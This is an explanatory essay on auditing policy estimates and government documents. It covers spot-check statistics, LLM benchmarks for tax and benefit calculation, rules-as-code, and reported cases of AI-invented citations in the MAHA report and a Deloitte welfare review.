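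| Wrong claims | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 40 | 99% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 1 | 10% |

A spot check therefore works well for detecting careless work but poorly for finding a single fatal mistake. The auditor would have to check 211 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of four errors. If there were only one error, the auditor would have to check 380 claims, nearly the whole analysis, to have the same chance of finding it.

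A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 27 of the 400 claims were wrong, a random sample of 40 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. An auditor who finds no errors can reasonably say that fewer than about 7 percent of the claims are wrong, but cannot rule out an error that changes the conclusion.

### Check the claims that move the answer

The formula treats all claims as equal, and they rarely are. In the top-rate estimate, some plausible mistakes matter far more than others.

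| Possible mistake | Effect on the $41.1 billion |
|---|---|
| Using the 2025 thresholds for 2026 | Well under $1 billion |
| Top-rate income grew 5.7 percent a year from 2018, not 9.2 | About −$10 billion |
| The elasticity is 0.40, not zero | About −$10 billion |

It makes sense to check claims in order of the chance that each is wrong multiplied by how far the error would move the result. The dependency graph helps with this, because it shows that an error in D passes through E to G, while an error in a footnote affects no other claim. The effects of separate errors can't simply be added together. If both of the larger mistakes are real, the gain is about $24 billion, rather than the $21 billion found by subtracting each effect separately, because the behavioural response applies to a smaller amount of income.

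Suppose ten of the 400 claims account for nearly all of the result. The auditor can check all ten and draw the other 30 of the 40 checks at random from the remaining 390 claims. If the one serious error is among the ten, the chance of examining it rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. The chance of finding errors among the other 390 claims falls slightly. If there are four, the chance of finding at least one is 27 percent, compared with 34 percent when all 40 checks are random.

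I would not spend the whole budget on the important claims, even so.

The ranking depends on the auditor's judgement, and an auditor who has misunderstood the analysis will rank the claims wrongly. Checking some claims at random offers some protection against this. It also keeps authors careful with every claim, provided nobody knows in advance which ones the auditor will pick.

### People who see only one step

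Another problem with splitting the work among many checkers is that each may see very little of the whole. Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied this under the name factored cognition, which means solving a complex problem by dividing it into small tasks for people who each have minimal context. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes Ought's experiment with short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps.

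The participants exposed some of the false claims, because an argument for a false claim often needs at least one implausible step. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Longer sound arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If checkers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound steps, a sound argument with 20 steps has only a 36 percent chance of passing every check (0.95²⁰). An auditor should therefore re-examine a step that one checker rejects before rejecting the argument.

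### Automatic claim checking

Language models can now split an analysis into claims and do much of the checking. *FActScore* (2023), an influential early method by Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, broke biographies written by language models into short "atomic" facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. The ChatGPT of the time scored 58 percent. An automatic version of the method came within 2 percentage points of the score from human checkers, but that is the error in the average, where wrong verdicts on individual facts can cancel out, as errors in a budget forecast can.

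Later work gives a better estimate of how often automated checks of single claims are wrong. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues had a language model check facts with Google searches. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the model correct in 76. If that sample is typical, the model was wrong on about 7 percent of all the facts, plus any that it and the annotators both got wrong. The figure is similar for claims that rest on code. In the 2026 test of coding agents by Alizadeh and colleagues, the better agent failed 6.6 percent of its tasks.

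Extraction can fail before checking starts. Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), built a system called Claimify that leaves out a sentence when its meaning remains ambiguous. They found that 99 percent of the claims it extracted followed from the original sentence. That figure covers only extraction, because a claim can follow from its sentence and still be false.

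Software can reduce the number of claims a person has to check, even if it makes mistakes. Suppose it checks all 400 claims and misjudges 7 percent of them, true and false alike. If four are wrong, it will flag about 28 true claims and probably three or four of the false ones. A person then has about 32 claims to check, far fewer than the 211 needed for a good chance of finding even one error by random sampling. This assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. If the same language model wrote the analysis and checks it, it may well miss its own errors.

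### What claim-by-claim checking misses

An analysis can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Wamhoff and Davis write that 85 percent of the income of people making over $10 million would not have been taxed at Trump's higher rate, which is correct on their definition. But that 85 percent includes $176 billion of business income that would have been taxed more heavily, though not at the full 39.6 percent, and would have supplied nearly half of the extra revenue. They explain this in the article, but a checker who saw only the extracted sentence would approve it without learning about the business income.

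Automatic checkers can also miss deception when each statement is true. For *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), Danna Zheng, Mirella Lapata and Jeff Pan made deceptive stories by rearranging true statements. The checkers they tested scored below 65 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. The remedy is to add the unstated claim "nothing important is missing" to the list and have someone who disagrees with the conclusion check it.

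Combining true claims can also introduce errors. In the PSL model, the higher top rate raises $465 billion over ten years, and taxing capital gains and dividends as ordinary income raises $2,772 billion. If behaviour stays the same, the sum, $3,237 billion, is too low for the two reforms combined, because together they would apply the higher rate to capital gains as well. Each step that combines claims therefore needs its own line in the list and its own check.

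An extracted claim should always keep its subject, period and conditions, because context is easily lost when an analysis is split up. For example, Bivens writes that behavioural effects tend to cut simple revenue estimates by roughly 25 percent. Applying that cut to the $41.1 billion gives $31 billion, which happens to match the result for an elasticity of 0.40. But Bivens was describing a surtax on all income above $1 million, including capital gains. CBO expects fewer behavioural responses to a tax on such a broad measure, because people have fewer ways to shift income to avoid it. The 25 percent may therefore be too small for a rise in the ordinary rate.

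Claims can also share an assumption that isn't on the list. For example, the Yale and PSL estimates for the top rate nearly match, but both use the same 2015 tax file. Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for a version with lower thresholds was $402 billion, 13 percent below Yale's, even though taxing more income at 39.6 percent should raise more money. An auditor who extends the dependency graph back to the raw data is more likely to notice when two apparently separate claims have the same source.

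Some disagreements remain after the claims are checked. Bivens holds that taxes on the very rich could close the country's fiscal gap, while Michel's title says that taxing the rich can't close the deficit. Breaking the two analyses into separate claims removes much of the apparent contradiction. Michel considers only income tax and compares it with $24.4 trillion of projected deficits over ten years. Bivens includes a wealth tax, which the Tax Policy Center estimated would raise $6.8 trillion, and aims only to stop debt from growing faster than the economy. Both calculations could be correct. But checking them would not settle whether the government should take a tenth of the largest fortunes every year, and neither would splitting that question into smaller ones.

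## Using language models to calculate and check policy effects

In an audit, a language model can check single claims, produce an estimate, or review a whole analysis that somebody else wrote. For example, a legislator who wants a second opinion on the cost of the child benefit could ask a model for the number, have it write code that other software runs on the survey data, or give it the budget office's analysis and ask what is wrong with it.

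| Use | What an auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the number | A number, usually with an explanation | Compare it with an independent calculation |
| Have the model write code | Code, input data and a result | Rerun the code, read it, and change one assumption at a time |
| Have the model review an analysis | A list of objections | Check each objection, but not what the model missed |

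The explanation beside a direct answer can look like a calculation, but nobody can rerun it, and asking again may produce a different number.

### Asking for the number

Most tests of direct answers use tax returns, because a return has one right answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information they needed to complete 51 fairly simple, invented federal returns. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 percent of graded lines right but only 32 percent of whole returns, because one early mistake makes the lines that depend on it wrong.

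Some of the mistakes were tiny. On a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets and got $2,789, but the IRS requires people with incomes under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. A $3 error matters on a tax return but hardly at all in a budget estimate, so a score that allows small errors is fairer for policy analysis. Allowing errors of up to $5 a line raises Gemini's score to 52 percent.

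Much newer models do only slightly better without web search. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested them in autumn 2026 on returns for tax year 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38 percent of the returns entirely right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 percent. With web search, they got 66 and 64 percent. Searching probably helped because the 2025 reconciliation act had changed some of the rules.

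Agents with more tools do about as well on a harder task. In *TaxLab*, a test from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, an agent fills in a tax return using IRS guidance and has to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting every checked field right on 64.0 percent of returns. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right on 81.8 percent of returns, but got every checked field right on at most 64.0 percent. At least one in six of its returns therefore had the right final result but a wrong entry somewhere, which an auditor who compared only the totals would have missed.

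Benefits are harder to test, because the rules vary by state and people leave out facts that matter. The evaluation company Vals AI wrote 459 questions about federal food assistance, and policy experts checked the marking schemes. On October 12, 2026, the best model on its *Public Benefits Bench* was Claude Opus 5, with 76.93 percent. The leader in June had scored 68.1 percent. In the June study, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average score by about 25 points, while web search alone added about 5. The models often failed on questions about local office procedures that agencies do not publish, which an outside human analyst would not know either.

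PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* tests how well language models can estimate the taxes that sampled American and British households would pay and the benefits they would receive under 2026 rules, using only what the models learned in training. An earlier version, *PolicyBench v2* (Max Ghenis, 2026), tested five models on 100 households and 14 programmes or totals, with and without access to PolicyEngine's software. Because that software also produces the answer key, a model that uses it will match the key whenever it enters the household's details correctly, even if the software applies the law incorrectly.

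### Having the model write code

Han and colleagues also had models turn the tax forms into a program, which took five steps:

1. Ordinary software extracts every cell from the form and creates an empty function (a small, separate piece of code) for each one.
2. A language model fills in each function, following the official instructions for that cell.
3. The program runs on example returns with known answers and compares the results cell by cell.
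4. The model rewrites any function that gave a wrong value, and the program runs again.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it on TaxCalcBench returns that played no part in the earlier steps.

They compared this with simpler ways of using the same models.

| Share of 2025 returns entirely correct | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% | 40% |
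| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Code, first attempt | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Code, run and repaired as a whole | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Code, run and repaired cell by cell | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |

Nearly all of GPT-6's gain came from writing code. The two Claude models also needed to run the code and fix it, and they did better with ordinary debugging than with the cell-by-cell method the paper proposes. The cell-by-cell method helped the older GPT-5.5 most, which scored 95 percent with it and 37.5 percent with ordinary debugging.

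The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but the scores for direct answers are all multiples of 2 percent and those for code are all multiples of 2.5 percent. This suggests that direct answers were tested on 50 returns and code on 40, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. The gap between them is too large for this difference in test sets to explain.

Part of the program also remains untested even after a perfect score. The test tax returns run 73 percent of the code's branches, the alternative paths it takes for different taxpayers. A reform that changes the rules for an unusual group could depend on an untested branch.

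The finished program has more than 10,000 lines, but an auditor can check it in small pieces because each function matches one cell on a form. A reader who doubts the limit on the state and local tax deduction can find the few lines that calculate it and compare them with the instructions. This structure also makes errors easier to trace. On 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 got 91 percent of cells right but only 35 percent of returns, mainly because it had misread the line that calculates the refund. Correcting that one function would fix most of the incorrect returns.

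Running code matters just as much for statistics. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), from the research company Mathematica, tested models on 35 tasks based on a large census survey. The tasks ranged from weighted population counts, like the 200,000 children under six in the child benefit estimate, to measuring the effect of one variable on another. Without access to the data, the models often made errors large enough to change a decision. When they could run code on the data, they got between 75 and 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right, depending on the model. Every model did worse when variables were poorly labelled.

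This ability is recent. In November 2025, the Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible* reported that AI research assistants failed every task that required several data files or even basic analysis. The tasks differed from Mathematica's, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress.

Code also makes an analysis easy to repeat. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI agents and human economists estimated the same causal effects. The median estimates were similar. Separate runs of the same AI systems gave quite different answers, though the human estimates had more extreme values. An analyst who uses an agent should therefore run it many times and publish the spread, since a single run could fall anywhere within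 it.

### Rules and facts in a logic program

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) use a language model to translate the legal rules and the facts of a case into a logic program. Conventional software called a solver then applies the rules mechanically to compute the tax, so the language model does no arithmetic.

The child benefit's main rule might look like this in Prolog, the language they use:

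`pays(Parent, Child, 100) :- parent(Parent, Child), age(Child, A), A < 6, claimed(Parent, Child).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Under this rule, the state pays a parent $100 a month for a child if the parent has that child, the child is under six, and the parent has claimed the payment. The facts of a case go on separate lines, such as `age(leo, 4)`. If no line records a claim for Leo, the solver finds no payment.

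A reader can compare each condition with a phrase in the bill. The analyst who treated the payment as automatic would have left out `claimed`, and anyone who had read "may claim" in the bill could notice the omission. The solver gives the same result every time and can list the rules it used, but it cannot check whether those rules are right.

If the translated program fails its checks, the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reports Jurayj and colleagues' results on a standard set of tax problems.

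| Percent of cases | Direct answer | Solver, rules translated by the model | Solver, rules translated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong, 34 unanswered | 50 right, 2 wrong, 48 unanswered |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong, 10 unanswered | 68 right, 7 wrong, 25 unanswered |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong, 30 unanswered | 38 right, 1 wrong, 61 unanswered |

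When GPT-5 answered directly, 24 percent of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 20 percent when a solver used rules that the model had translated, and to 4 percent when people had translated the rules, so most of the improvement came from the human translation of the law. Relying on people is less of a drawback because they have to translate a law only once and can then apply it to any number of households. Jurayj and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost much less than Americans now spend on filing their taxes, even including penalties for errors.

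Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and human-written rules. On problems that asked for the tax owed, Gemini 3 Pro got 81 percent right when it answered directly and 88 percent with the solver. GPT-4o improved from 10 percent to 82 percent with the solver. On questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, direct answers were more accurate.

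They also changed numbers in the rules and the cases, because they found signs that many models had seen the test problems in training. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5's accuracy when answering directly fell from 98 to 73 percent, while its accuracy with the solver stayed at 95 percent. This is the paper's most useful result for policy analysis, because no model has memorised a proposed reform. Scores on existing law therefore probably overstate how well a model can answer directly about a new bill.

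Governments could translate laws into code themselves and publish the code with the law, an approach called rules as code. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments at Georgetown University on food assistance and Medicaid rules in seven states. The researchers asked chatbots about eligibility and had a model summarise official policy documents, fill in a fixed template with each state's rules, and write software to decide who qualifies. The models did better when the logic was simple and the instructions detailed. Complicated rules needed outside knowledge and human review.

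The Georgetown team ran these experiments mostly in 2024 with GPT-4o and similar models, so the scores are out of date. The advice to have people review the translated rules still fits the evidence from Jurayj and colleagues. Tax forms are also an unusually easy case, because the IRS writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers and explains each step.

The IRS does not provide correct answers for testing tax software, but auditors can still test rules translated into code by comparing the results for related cases. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses this method, called metamorphic testing. For example, if two households differ only in the size of a deduction, the one with the larger deduction should not owe more tax. If it does, the code has an error, though code that passes the test may still contain errors.

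A logic program covers only the rules in the law. The bill does not specify what share of parents will claim the child benefit, and a solver would use either 70 or 80 percent without checking which is more accurate.

### Having a model review an analysis

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at RAND (2026) asked AI systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories, which separated, for instance, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones. The systems got 48 to 54 percent right, while guessing among six equally common categories would give about 17 percent. The setups were basic, and the researchers suggest trying newer reasoning models. The score also combines missed errors with errors reported where none exist, and an auditor needs to know how often each happens.

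The reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often audits by AI agents would raise false alarms. They left out papers that seemed impossible to reproduce because data were missing, so when an agent failed to reproduce a published result, the agent had usually made the mistake. An auditor who treated each failure as an error in the paper would have been wrong on about 7 percent of tasks with Claude Code and nearly 40 percent with Codex.

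Suppose 10 of 100 published results are wrong, and an agent flags all 10 because it cannot reproduce them. At a false-alarm rate of 7 percent, it also flags about six of the 90 correct results. At 40 percent, it flags 36 of them, so most of its flags are false. An auditor can accept the first rate but not the second, at least if the flags go to the press without further checks.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter kind of reproduction, closer to the reverse engineering of CBO's minimum wage report. They gave agents structured descriptions of the methods in 48 papers whose results people had already verified as reproducible. The agents wrote their own code without seeing the papers, the original code or the results, so they could not copy the expected numbers. They recovered most of the results, and the researchers traced the remaining failures both to the agents' mistakes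 and to papers that did not fully describe their methods. When an agent gets a different number, the auditor should therefore ask the original analysts about it before calling it an error.

False alarms matter less when a reviewer must prove its findings. Han and colleagues took 50 cells from the tax program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and had Claude Code compare each with the reference version. Claude Code proved that the two versions always give the same answer for 43 cells, and it found a case in which they differ for each of the other seven. The researchers confirmed all seven differences by hand, and six were errors by Opus 5.5.

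The seventh was an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the official instructions give $200,000. Anyone can check such a finding by running the two versions on one example. But the method only finds differences, so if both versions implement the law incorrectly in the same way, the proof will succeed despite the error.

PolicyEngine (2025) tested a system in which one AI agent fetched data, a second wrote the scripts and a third drafted the report. The agents did better at showing how a reform affects people at different incomes than at handling interactions between benefits, which suggests that a human reviewer should check those interactions first. The child benefit would involve such an interaction if another programme counted the $100 as income and cut its own payment.

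### AI-assisted budget scores

According to the summary in RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026), a *Washington Post* opinion piece of November 27, 2026 argues that CBO will face more competition than ever, and that this is good for both Congress and CBO. Some of that competition already exists. RAND's February podcast episode *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026) introduced a budget model that uses AI to break down spending and tax policy. PolicyEngine's software is open, so a language model can write a script that changes a tax rate in the software and returns a revenue estimate within minutes.

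There is plenty of demand for cost estimates. Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) reports that 395 bills were waiting for a CBO estimate, even though the agency had increased its output. For some of these bills, an outside score may be the only one available before a vote. It would also be the hardest kind to trust, because there would be no official figure to compare it with.

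Outside groups could start earning that trust by scoring bills that CBO is about to score and publishing their results first. If CBO's score is already public, a language model may repeat it from training data or a web search. Both scores would need to use the same version of the bill, the same baseline and the same years. After 30 or 40 bills, readers would know how much a group's scores typically differ from CBO's and on which subjects, but not whose scores are more accurate, because few can be checked against measured outcomes.

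The main danger is that there will be too many scores to check. If ten groups each scored all 395 bills, there would be 3,950 scores. Checking them at half a day each would take about 2,000 working days, or a year's work for nine people. Congress already has a similar problem with AI-written bills, which its lawyers say take longer to fix than to draft (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Academics have similar worries. Anthropic reports that researchers are more optimistic about AI helping to write publishable papers than about its effect on the social sciences as a whole.

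But the half-day figure is for a person doing all the checking. If a score comes with its code and data, software can rerun it, change the main assumptions and report which scores fail or give different results, so people need to read only those. A chatbot's number without code and data can't be checked this way, and an auditor short of time can reasonably ignore it.

### When the checkers make the same mistake

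Using several models as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, three reviewers will all miss the same error only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 10 percent of errors, and adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring that below 10 percent.

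Some evidence suggests that models from different companies miss the same things. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, includes a public question comparing tax credits for business partners in New York and California. Of 18 models, 11 left out the same required point, about partners who receive credits from more than one business. They included Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3, which come from three companies, so buying reviews from all three would not have revealed the omission. However, this is only one question, and because it did not mention such partners, some of the models may have left the point out as irrelevant.

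On Public Benefits Bench, Vals AI found that strong and weak models have trouble with the same stages of the benefits process. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because average scores for all but one stage, which has only six questions, fall between 56 and 61 percent, and models can do equally badly on a stage while failing different questions. TaxLab suggests that models of different strength make different errors, since the stronger models' errors cluster in a few tax issues while weaker models fail more broadly.

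In Grundl's study, every model that acted as reviewer ranked the same three AI systems in the same order, with the human researchers last, according to Marginal Revolution. The AI work may have been better, or the reviewers may have favored work that resembled their own. Their agreement is consistent with either explanation. Human reviewers who did not know who had written each analysis could help settle the question.

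Scores can also share errors that don't come from training. If ten language models all run PolicyEngine's software on the same survey, their scores will agree, and all ten will contain any mistake in the software or the survey. The Yale and PSL tax models have the same weakness because they share a tax file. Before treating agreement between AI-assisted scores as confirmation, an auditor should find out which tax model and dataset each score used.

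## Auditing government documents drafted with language models

Legislators and officials also use language models to write documents with few calculations, such as bills, summaries, reviews of research and digests of public comments. An auditor can't rerun these documents as they would a tax model, so they have to rely on the references, the wording and any record of how the text was written.

| Use | What the model does | Who reviews the output | What the public can see | Evaluation |
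|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Byrd Bot", Republican Study Committee | Drafts budget provisions to fit Senate rules | The Senate parliamentarian, once a bill gets that far | Its purpose, in general terms | None announced |
| Bills from House staff and outside groups | Writes legislative text | House Office of the Legislative Counsel | Mostly anonymous interviews | Reviewers' impressions |
| Bill summaries, Congressional Research Service | Summarises bills | The service's own analysts | Testimony to Congress | Under 3 percent met the service's standards |
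| Consult, UK government | Sorts consultation responses by theme | Policy officials | Code, processing steps, test reports | Several live tests |
| Consultation Analysis Tool, UK Department for Transport | The same | Officials and social researchers | Method and test report | Blind and live tests |

### Bills and summaries

In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with an AI tool, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The committee describes the tool as "trained on thousands of Byrd Rule documents" (Deseret News, 2026). The Byrd Rule restricts reconciliation bills to provisions that affect the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian decides which provisions qualify. Her rulings kept several Republican policies out of the 2025 act. The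 committee's chairman, August Pfluger, mainly wants to use the tool to fix problems before a bill reaches the Senate. Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, also hopes to use it in arguments with the parliamentarian.

The committee could easily test the tool by withholding the 2025 rulings, asking the tool to predict them, and publishing its accuracy alongside that of a baseline that always predicts "allowed".

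Much more AI-drafted text reaches the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Stan summarises *Politico*'s interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. They describe small mistakes with serious consequences. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that a model may cite the wrong statute or define "state" as the 50 states, which excludes Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a programme. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said AI cannot tell whether a member wants a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. If a model drafted the child benefit as a credit that only reduces tax owed, parents too poor to owe income tax would get nothing.

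The claim that these drafts take longer to fix than a new bill takes to write comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office, and nobody has published timings. Gizmodo reports that requests to the office were 72 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, but there is no count of how many involved chatbot drafts. In 2023 and 2024 the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every one that members introduced. It has 59 percent more lawyers than in the Congress of 2019–2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22 percent, which is a problem if only experienced drafters notice the new errors.

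The Congressional Research Service tested six models on summarising about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The figure is a poor guide to how often current models get a bill wrong, because some of the tested models must be old by now and a summary could fail for clumsy wording as well as for a false statement. The service's director, Karen Donfried, still told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" for analysis. She suggested instead using AI to pick out the bills going to the floor so that analysts can summarise those first.

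Congressional offices sometimes disclose their use of language models by accident. That same week, an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office included the words "Claude responded". A congressional aide who uses Claude for his office's communications budget told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he did not know all the rules for using it.

Some legislators want models to review regulations as well. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 917* (2026), introduced in March, would require an AI review of the state's administrative rules every year. A federal agency that let a model write or cut a rule would still have to defend its reasons in court.

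### Sorting comments from the public

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. A government unit called the Incubator for AI built Consult to help read the responses. The tool proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model labels every response with the themes it mentions. DSIT's *Consult*, an entry in the government's public record of algorithms, describes the processing steps, and the code is open.

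The evaluators measure agreement with a score called F1, calculated for each response and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × themes both chose ÷ (themes the tool chose + themes the person chose)

If Consult picks themes A and B and a reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.8.

| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's labels first? | Tool and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
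| Consult, consultation on disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, 11 questions | No | 0.75 | – |
| Transport tool, 7 questions in live use | Yes | 0.93 | – |

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), on the benefits consultation, concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. But both reviewers had started from Consult's labels. Suppose two people each independently change a random quarter of the labels. Each will match Consult on 75 percent of responses, but both will keep Consult's label on only 56 percent, so they will agree with each other less often than with Consult. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how closely Consult would match people who labelled the responses without seeing its labels first.

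The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 0.75 in a blind test and 0.93 in a test where researchers corrected labels already on the screen. The tests used different consultations, so the gap has other causes too, but an auditor should give more weight to the blind score.

Labelling errors can also change which view appears most common. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Scottish test, describes the tool's ranking of themes as almost identical to the reviewers'. On the question used as an illustration, Consult found 318 responses mentioning theme A and 277 mentioning theme B. After review, A had 250 and B had 329. The report points out that the same three themes remained the top three, but a minister relying on the unreviewed counts would have named the wrong theme as the public's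 most common view.

Missing themes are a bigger worry, because a response with no suitable label drops out of the count. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers later said that most of what they had labelled "Other" fit themes that were in Consult's longer list before the final cut. The Department for Transport's tool, working alone, found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found.

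After the Scottish test, the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response. The reviewers in that test liked the idea but wanted more confidence in the labels first.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in American children that cited more than 500 sources. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of those sources did not appear to exist. When the reporters checked the citation for one of them, a paper on teenage anxiety, they found a dead link and no such paper in the journal issue cited. They then wrote to the listed first author, Katherine Keyes, who had not written it.

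Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counts four invented titles and three misdescribed papers among the seven citations. NOTUS reporters also found that the report misread real studies. It cited a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep, and a review of antidepressants as evidence about therapy, which the review had not examined.

The administration replaced the false references within days. A health department spokesperson said the "substance" of the report remained the same.

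| Original claim | After correction | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 percent of adolescents report anxiety symptoms and 15–20 percent depressive symptoms | New source gives 21 and 17 percent | Almost none |
| 25–40 percent of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | "There is evidence of overprescription", with no figure | Weaker |
| Antidepressant advertising is linked to inappropriate requests from parents | Advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use, citing data from 1994–2001 | Weaker, with older evidence |

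The updated version kept the commission's overall message but changed or removed two of these three claims. NOTUS later reported new errors in that version.

Nobody in the administration has confirmed that a language model was involved. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero. The evidence is circumstantial. The invented references were correctly formatted and named plausible journals, as chatbot references often do, and some links contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have seen in its output. One of these markers disappeared from the White House file during the afternoon after the story broke, according to *Washington Post* reporting in the Daily Herald. The markers are strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find or format references, but they do not show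 that it wrote any of the argument.

### Deloitte's welfare review

In the Australian case, the consulting firm Deloitte admitted using AI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired it to check the system that enforces conditions on welfare payments, and published the 237-page report in mid-2025. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists the report was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025).

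Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that a journalist alerted officials on August 22 to false citations in Deloitte's report. It cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and, according to the journalist, cited it for a point at odds with its argument. The report quoted two sentences from a judge that do not appear in the court's orders, an error that emerged in correspondence five days later (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). According to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge thought the false quotation was more serious than the nonexistent books because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the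 law.

Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but said nobody had told it that AI had caused the errors. It demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment, A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that it had not followed its own review procedures.

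Deloitte corrected the references and its summary of the court case, and said its findings and recommendations had not changed. It also added a note on AI to the methodology. Deloitte said the note covers the agreed work on computer code, so readers would not learn from it about the use of AI that probably caused the errors.

The findings may not have depended on the false references, since much of the review concerned software and business rules. In that case the references were decoration, or "tokens of legitimacy", as Rudge put it. Karp, in the *Australian Financial Review*, found new citation errors in the corrected version, and two academics questioned whether the real works that replaced the false ones were relevant. Writing a sentence first and then looking for something to cite is the wrong order. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted a further correction on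 February 3, 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on false references in another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada.

### An audit in five steps

1. Resolve every reference. Search for the exact title, follow the link, open the contents page of the journal issue and, if the work is still missing, ask its supposed author. This catches invented sources but not misused ones. Reporters at NOTUS spent five days on 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. If the two named on the story did nothing else, that is about nine minutes per citation. Software can do the first pass much faster and leave people the failures, many of which will be typing errors. Sampling is a false economy here, because 40 random citations would have had only a 43 percent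 chance of including one of the seven.

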